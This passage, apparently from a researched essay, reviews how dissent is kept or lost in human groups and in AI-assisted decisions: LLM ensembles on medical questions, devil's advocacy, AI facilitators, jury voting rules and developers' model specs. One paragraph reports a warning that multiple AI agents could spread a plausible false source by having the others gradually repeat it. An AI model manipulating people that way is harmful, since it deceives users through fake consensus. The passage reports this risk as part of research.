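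On MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers were wrong. The search overturned 14 of these but also about 27 of the 646 right ones, so accepting every change would have made the system less accurate. Wang and colleagues instead use the search result to decide when the system should leave a question to a clinician. Using that result and a check of whether the eight explanations supported one another, the system could answer 55% of the unanimous questions with an error rate of 9.0%.

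### When there is no answer key

Counting rescues and regressions requires knowing the right answers, so researchers test these methods on exams, mathematics and trivia. Several of the methods also need known answers to work. *Minority Sentinel* trains its program on them, and Wang and colleagues use them to set the level of doubt at which a question goes to a clinician.

Settings tuned on questions with known answers may not work on other questions. *Minority Sentinel* needed quite different thresholds for different tests. Wang and colleagues combined two sets of medical questions and found no single standard that met any of their target error rates, because unanimous answers were wrong more often in one set than in the other.

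Prelec and colleagues argue that their method can handle questions nobody can verify, such as legal disputes or what would have happened under a different policy. Their tests could not confirm this, since even the art questions had market prices as answers. The method also assumes that one answer is best supported by the evidence. If opening the clinic on Saturday turned out to be surprisingly popular, that would not make it the right choice, but members would learn that more of them supported it than they had realised. This would help a committee whose members each wrongly believe they are alone in their doubts.

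Signs of doubt are also useful if the group treats them as reasons to investigate rather than as verdicts. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest using models' predictions of one another's answers to flag risky questions, then searching for outside evidence or handing the question to someone else. The sentence encoders that pick out unusual opinions could similarly show a chair which comments to read, but not whether those comments are right.

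Many objections also contain a claim that someone can check, even if the decision as a whole has no right answer. In the clinic dispute, for example, the hospital can count the patients who can come only on Saturdays. The committee would then know whether the objection rests on a real problem, though it would still have to judge how much those patients' access is worth.

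## How can objections be preserved, and at what cost?

A committee can check a claim about Saturday patients only if someone makes the claim and it isn't dropped before someone else can look into it. People have tried to protect objections during meetings, in votes, in written results and, for language models, in training. Most of these methods take time or use up goodwill, and at least one has made things worse for the people it was supposed to help.

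### Appointing someone to object

One old way to preserve objections is to assign someone to object. The Catholic Church created the post of devil's advocate in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood, and abolished it in 1983. In a business meeting, a devil's advocate attacks the group's preferred plan, whatever their own view. In a related method, dialectical inquiry, the critic also proposes an alternative.

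Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) reported that groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry made better strategic decisions than groups told to reach a consensus. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) offers an explanation. Groups using either method produced better recommendations than their best member did alone, while consensus groups did not significantly improve on their average member and so gained little from working together. Roberto (2012) also reports that groups working on a hidden-profile murder mystery did much better when one member played devil's advocate.

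Charlan Nemeth suspected that people respond differently to a sincere objector than to someone assigned to object, and tested this in two experiments. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) gives a first-person account of both. In one, groups of four, separated by partitions, discussed by computer how much to pay an injured person. All the participants favoured a low sum. The messages they read from the others were scripted, and in some groups one supposed member argued for a high sum. The arguments were identical, but some participants believed they were the person's real opinion, while others knew that the experimenter had assigned the role. Afterwards, people who had faced a sincere dissenter listed thoughts on both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of their own position.

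The other experiment, reported in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), used a management problem to compare three kinds of devil's advocate with a dissenter whom nobody had asked to dissent. Participants did not know what the first devil's advocate really thought, knew that the second privately agreed with the majority, and knew that the third fully believed the assigned argument. All four followed the same script, but only the unprompted dissenter led people to think of more or better solutions.

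These results are less contradictory than they look. Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions after a scripted exchange, and did not test whether anyone reached a right answer. Schweiger's groups discussed a plan face to face, and were compared with groups that were trying to agree. An appointed critic can thus be better than no critic and still be a poor substitute for a real one. Appointed and real critics may also work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three repeatedly decide how to divide money between two alternatives. Only the groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate became less inclined to stick with a losing choice.

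This suggests that the hospital should find out who has doubts before assigning anyone to argue the other side. If all five members write down their views of the weekend move before the meeting, the chair can ask the pharmacist to speak first. If the chair instead asked the finance manager to play devil's advocate, the manager would probably argue about cost.

### Letting a language model object

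A language model can object without any career risk. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hidden-profile hiring task. In two-thirds of the groups, GPT-5 followed the text chat and could summarise it, prompt quiet members or argue for an alternative when agreement came too easily. It did not know the candidates' ratings. All three members chose the right candidate in 32.6% of groups without the model and 56.5% of groups with it. The success rate with the model was the same whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately.

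The experiment did not test the devil's advocate messages on their own, so those messages may have contributed little. The model also made groups much more likely to vote unanimously. Since a group counted as correct only if all three members chose the right candidate, some of the gain may have come from persuading one last member who disagreed. Groups in which the model wrote privately to members shared only slightly more of the decisive facts than groups without the model (an average of 1.9, against 1.7), yet they improved just as much.

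The best test of AI support for an outnumbered member is less encouraging. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) put 96 Koreans into groups of four, each with three "seniors" and a "junior". The seniors' instructions favoured a safe choice of team leader or contractor, while the junior's favoured a bold one. The junior knew that the seniors would decide whether he or she got a bonus. Each group made one decision without AI and another with it.

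In all groups, GPT-4o posted a counterargument after every eight messages. In half of them, the junior could also send it private messages, which it reworded and posted as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel, so they could not tell that some of the AI's objections came from a colleague. The table shows the juniors' average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, and how much they wrote.

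| Juniors' experience | No AI | AI counterarguments | Counterarguments and relayed messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |
| Characters typed | 578 | 535 | 709 |

The relay was meant to make dissent safe, but juniors who used it felt less safe, more marginalised and less satisfied. They wrote longer messages but not more of them, and the difference in length was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so Lee and colleagues are generous in saying that the relay increased participation.

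The interviews suggest why the relay failed. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." The junior lost nothing when the group ignored the AI's own counterarguments, but when the message came from the junior, the junior had to watch the group dismiss it and could not claim it. Juniors also had to follow the discussion, write to the AI and wait up to eight messages for it to post. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) similarly found that people were less willing to adopt proposals from partners they took to be AI, although this reluctance weakened in groups with many AI members.

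The counterarguments alone did better, but only 12 juniors experienced each version of the AI. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the same benefit in 48 people, but its scores match those of the counterargument groups in the larger study, so both papers probably report the same evidence. Final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, so juniors who enjoyed the discussion more may not have gained any influence over it.

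### What juries show about voting rules

Once some members have objected, the voting rule determines whether the others need to listen. American juries are the best-known test, because most states required unanimous verdicts in serious criminal trials while Oregon and Louisiana accepted ten votes out of twelve. The US Supreme Court allowed non-unanimous verdicts in *Apodaca v. Oregon* (1972), reasoning that they would save time and money and do little harm to deliberation.

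The Court was right that juries deliberate for less time when they can decide by majority, according to EBSCO's overview of the research. These juries also failed to reach a verdict less often, but the quality of their deliberation was lower and jurors were less satisfied with it. Once enough jurors agreed, they no longer had to consider what the others thought. In *Revisiting the Unanimity Requirement*, Diamond, Rose and Murphy (2005) studied actual civil jury deliberations, which researchers rarely get to observe, and saw serious reasons to question the move away from unanimity. In 2020 the Supreme Court required unanimity for serious crimes in every state.

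An Oregon trial described in *It's Unanimous* shows how little persuasion a majority rule can require. Three jurors held out for four hours. When it looked as though the discussion might run into the next day, one of them changed her vote, saying she did not want to come back. That made ten votes, enough to convict without answering the other two jurors' objections.

Unanimity would have kept those two in the discussion, but it would not have removed the pressure on them. In the 1950s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and found that the side with a majority on the first ballot won more than 90% of the time. *A Jury of One* cites research on mock juries in which minorities persuaded the others more easily when arguing for acquittal than for conviction. That makes sense if a juror who wants to acquit only has to raise a reasonable doubt.

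The main drawback of requiring unanimity is the hung jury, which cannot agree on a verdict and may lead to a second trial. States that wanted to keep majority verdicts complained that one or two holdouts caused 42% of hung juries, but by the same count, most hung juries were more evenly divided. *Why Do Juries Hang* also found that hung juries were less likely than other juries to have started with a large majority, and that they took their first vote sooner, on average within ten minutes. Early votes may commit jurors to a side, or divided juries may be quicker to take a vote, so the finding is a weak argument for delaying the first vote.

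Outvoted jurors are sometimes right. The Innocence Project counted 56 wrongful convictions in Louisiana, 13 of them by non-unanimous juries. Like the Challenger example, this count includes only failures, so it cannot be used to estimate how often outvoted jurors are right.

The earlier example of the hospital's five reviewers, each right 70% of the time, shows the benefit of a stricter rule. Suppose they vote without discussion and their errors are independent.

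| Votes needed to go ahead | Sound plans approved | Unsound plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 84% | 16% |
| 4 of 5 | 53% | 3% |
| 5 of 5 | 17% | 0.2% |

Unanimity blocks nearly every bad plan and five out of six good ones. Discussion would save some of the good plans, but it would also give four people time to wear down the fifth. Unanimity is therefore most attractive when doing nothing is fairly safe and a mistake is hard to reverse. The records move, which could be postponed by a week, fits that description. Unanimity would be a bad rule for an emergency department deciding how to treat a bleeding patient.

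### Writing the disagreement down

A minority report disrupts a group's work less than a veto because the group still decides by its usual rule, while members who disagree publish their reasons alongside the decision. The US House of Representatives, for example, lets committee members add minority views to a committee's report. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger disaster, reported in an appendix that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher figures from engineers and the very low ones from management.

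A minority report records the reasons for an objection, which a ballot leaves out, and its writers don't need anyone else to agree on the wording. But it works only if someone with the power to act reads it in time. If the pharmacist's dissent is in an appendix that the director doesn't open until Monday, the warnings will already have been off all weekend.

Large consultations need something shorter than a dissent from every participant. Generative social choice, which Sara Fish and colleagues proposed in 2023, produces a small set of statements, called a slate, instead of one. If a slate has four statements and 20 people take part, any five who share a view should get a statement they support. A language model writes candidate statements and predicts how highly each person would rate them. The system chooses the statement with the highest fifth-best predicted rating, assigns it to the five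 people predicted to rate it highest, and repeats the process with everyone else.

Suppose the 20 are hospital staff discussing the walk-in clinic. Eleven want to close it all weekend, five want it open on Saturday and four want to postpone the move.

| Round | People served | Possible statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Five who want to close | Close all weekend, because an empty building makes the move safer |
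| 2 | Five more who want to close | Close all weekend, because it costs least |
| 3 | Five who want Saturday opening | Open on Saturday, because some patients cannot come on weekdays |
| 4 | One who wants to close, four who want to postpone | Close, but only after a successful trial run |

This method gives the Saturday camp its own statement, including its reason, whereas a vote for a single statement would have left only the closers' view. The four who want to postpone are one short of the five needed for their own statement, so they have to share a compromise. If the model's predictions are accurate, the method guarantees that no five people will all rate an omitted statement higher than any of them rates the one they received.

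In a trial with 100 Americans on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 said that a slate of five statements represented them mostly or perfectly. That is a good result for dissent over values, but the method offers much less to a lone expert because it protects a view according to how many people share it. A group of five would need five statements to guarantee the pharmacist one, and the slate would then list every member's opinion.

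Another way to preserve objections is to show readers how opinions are distributed. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) points to discussion websites, such as Pol.is, that display this distribution so that participants can see both agreement and legitimate disagreement. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) proposes that AI syntheses report both common ground and the tensions people cannot reconcile, along with the reasons and emotions behind them. Revel and Pénigaud would use such a synthesis to guide further discussion and never as a binding decision, because they argue that no method can extract a single true "will" from people who disagree.

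A chart of opinion still needs words, because "80% support, 20% oppose" does not mention allergy warnings.

### Keeping raters apart in training

Jury learning applies a similar idea to the people who label training data. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues introduced it in 2022 for tasks such as deciding whether an online comment is toxic. The model learns to predict how each rater would label a comment, instead of learning the majority's label. A developer then specifies a jury, such as twelve people, six of them from the group the comment is about. The system draws raters who fit the description, predicts each one's label and combines the predictions. When practitioners chose their own juries, the results differed from the usual classifier's on 14% of comments.

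Any training method has to choose whose judgments count, and jury learning makes that choice visible. In ordinary training, the choice falls to whoever happened to rate the data, and nobody has to defend it. Unlike MaxMin-RLHF, which works with groups of raters, jury learning also lets a developer see how the jurors split, for example seven to five, and who was in the minority.

The jurors are only predictions, though, so they cannot contribute new observations. A simulated pharmacist might vote against a reassuring answer about drug warnings, but only a real one could report that the schedule leaves a gap. Modelling labellers separately also did not make Muhumuza and colleagues' classifier more accurate.

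### What developers tell models to do

Developers also write rules for how a model should handle disagreement. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should take an objective point of view by default. On disputed topics, they should describe the significant positions fairly, particularly those supported by reliable sources, and give each proportionate attention. On moral questions, they should generally provide context without taking sides, but they should not treat something like slavery as an open question.

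Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is similar on contested values. It asks Claude to be even-handed where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and generally not to volunteer opinions on heated political issues. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, and the constitution explicitly rejects false balance. It goes further than the Model Spec on dissent from authority by asking that Claude's confidence follow the evidence and sound reasoning even when these conflict with official scientific or government positions.

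Both documents thus treat facts and values differently, as Coyne recommends for raters. The difference between the two documents matters when a dissenter is correct. A model that gives attention in proportion to reliable support will usually be right, but will give little space to a new, correct objection. If a model instead trusts its own reading of the evidence, it could support that objection, but it could also be confidently wrong in front of millions of people. Neither document gives a test for telling whether the model is supporting a correct objection or making a confident error. Written instructions are also not evidence of how a model behaves.

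### What preservation costs

False balance means giving a poorly supported view as much weight as a well-supported one. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that about half of a sample of articles in leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to the ideas that humans were warming the climate and that the warming was natural. Readers would have thought scientists were evenly split. A summary that calls a four-to-one vote "divided" makes the same mistake. Reporting the vote count largely solves the problem on questions of value, but it isn't enough on questions of fact, because a lone objector may be an expert or a crank.

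Objections also take time. Juries that must be unanimous deliberate longer, and Stone, Sivitanides and Magro found in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* that groups with a devil's advocate identified better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans than groups using dialectical inquiry. When a decision is easy to reverse, it may take less time to act and then correct any mistake.

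The effect on satisfaction is less predictable. In Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, middle managers made better decisions with a devil's advocate but were less willing to accept them, which matters if the same people have to carry out the plan. Yet junior participants in Lee and colleagues' study were happier when an AI argued with everyone, and jurors were less satisfied under the quicker rule. Being ignored seems to bother people at least as much as arguing does.

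Insincere minorities can use any protection meant for sincere ones. A juror with a veto can hold out for no good reason, and organised campaigners can flood a consultation until they are numerous enough to claim a statement on the slate. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, warn that passing on minority opinions without checking them may introduce new biases. People can also use an anonymous channel to send abuse or to make a majority look bigger.

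For *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, Lee and Lee (2026) had 127 people discuss factual claims and policy questions with three AI agents. When two agents agreed with the participant and one did not, some participants dismissed the supporters as "yes-men" and considered the dissenter more independent. Lee and Lee also warn that someone could exploit that trust by having one agent cite a plausible but false source and letting the others gradually repeat it.

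The best defence is to make it easier for an objection to be heard than to change a decision. Anyone may put a reason on the record, but it changes a factual decision only if it survives a check. Such a check would stop most false claims about allergy warnings, but it would take an hour. This approach does not work for disagreements about values, because no check can settle them.

### A checklist for auditing a summary

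The proposed checklist below is based on these findings, but nobody has tested it as a whole. It applies to summaries written by a person or a model, and whoever uses it needs the original comments.

1. **List the objections before reading the summary.** Record each one with its reason and the number of people who hold it. Someone who supports the plan for an unusual reason, or with a condition, belongs on the list too.
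2. **Separate facts from values.** Split any objection that contains both.
3. **Look for the reason, not just the position.** "Some members had concerns" does not count. Names, times and quantities are usually the first things to check.
4. **Compare the wording with the numbers.** "The group agreed" should not describe a four-to-one vote, and neither should "opinion was divided".
5. **Take the objection out and summarise again.** If a model wrote the summary, run it several times with the objection and several times without. If the two sets look alike, the objection had no effect.
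6. **Ask the objectors privately whether the summary states their view.** Readers who never saw the objection cannot tell that it is missing.
7. **Record what happened to each factual claim.** Say who checked it and what they found. If nobody has, name someone to do it before the decision takes effect.

A short hospital summary could pass: "Four of the five reviewers support the weekend move. The pharmacist objects that no allergy warnings will run from Friday night until Monday. The records manager will check the schedule by Wednesday, and the move will not start until she reports."
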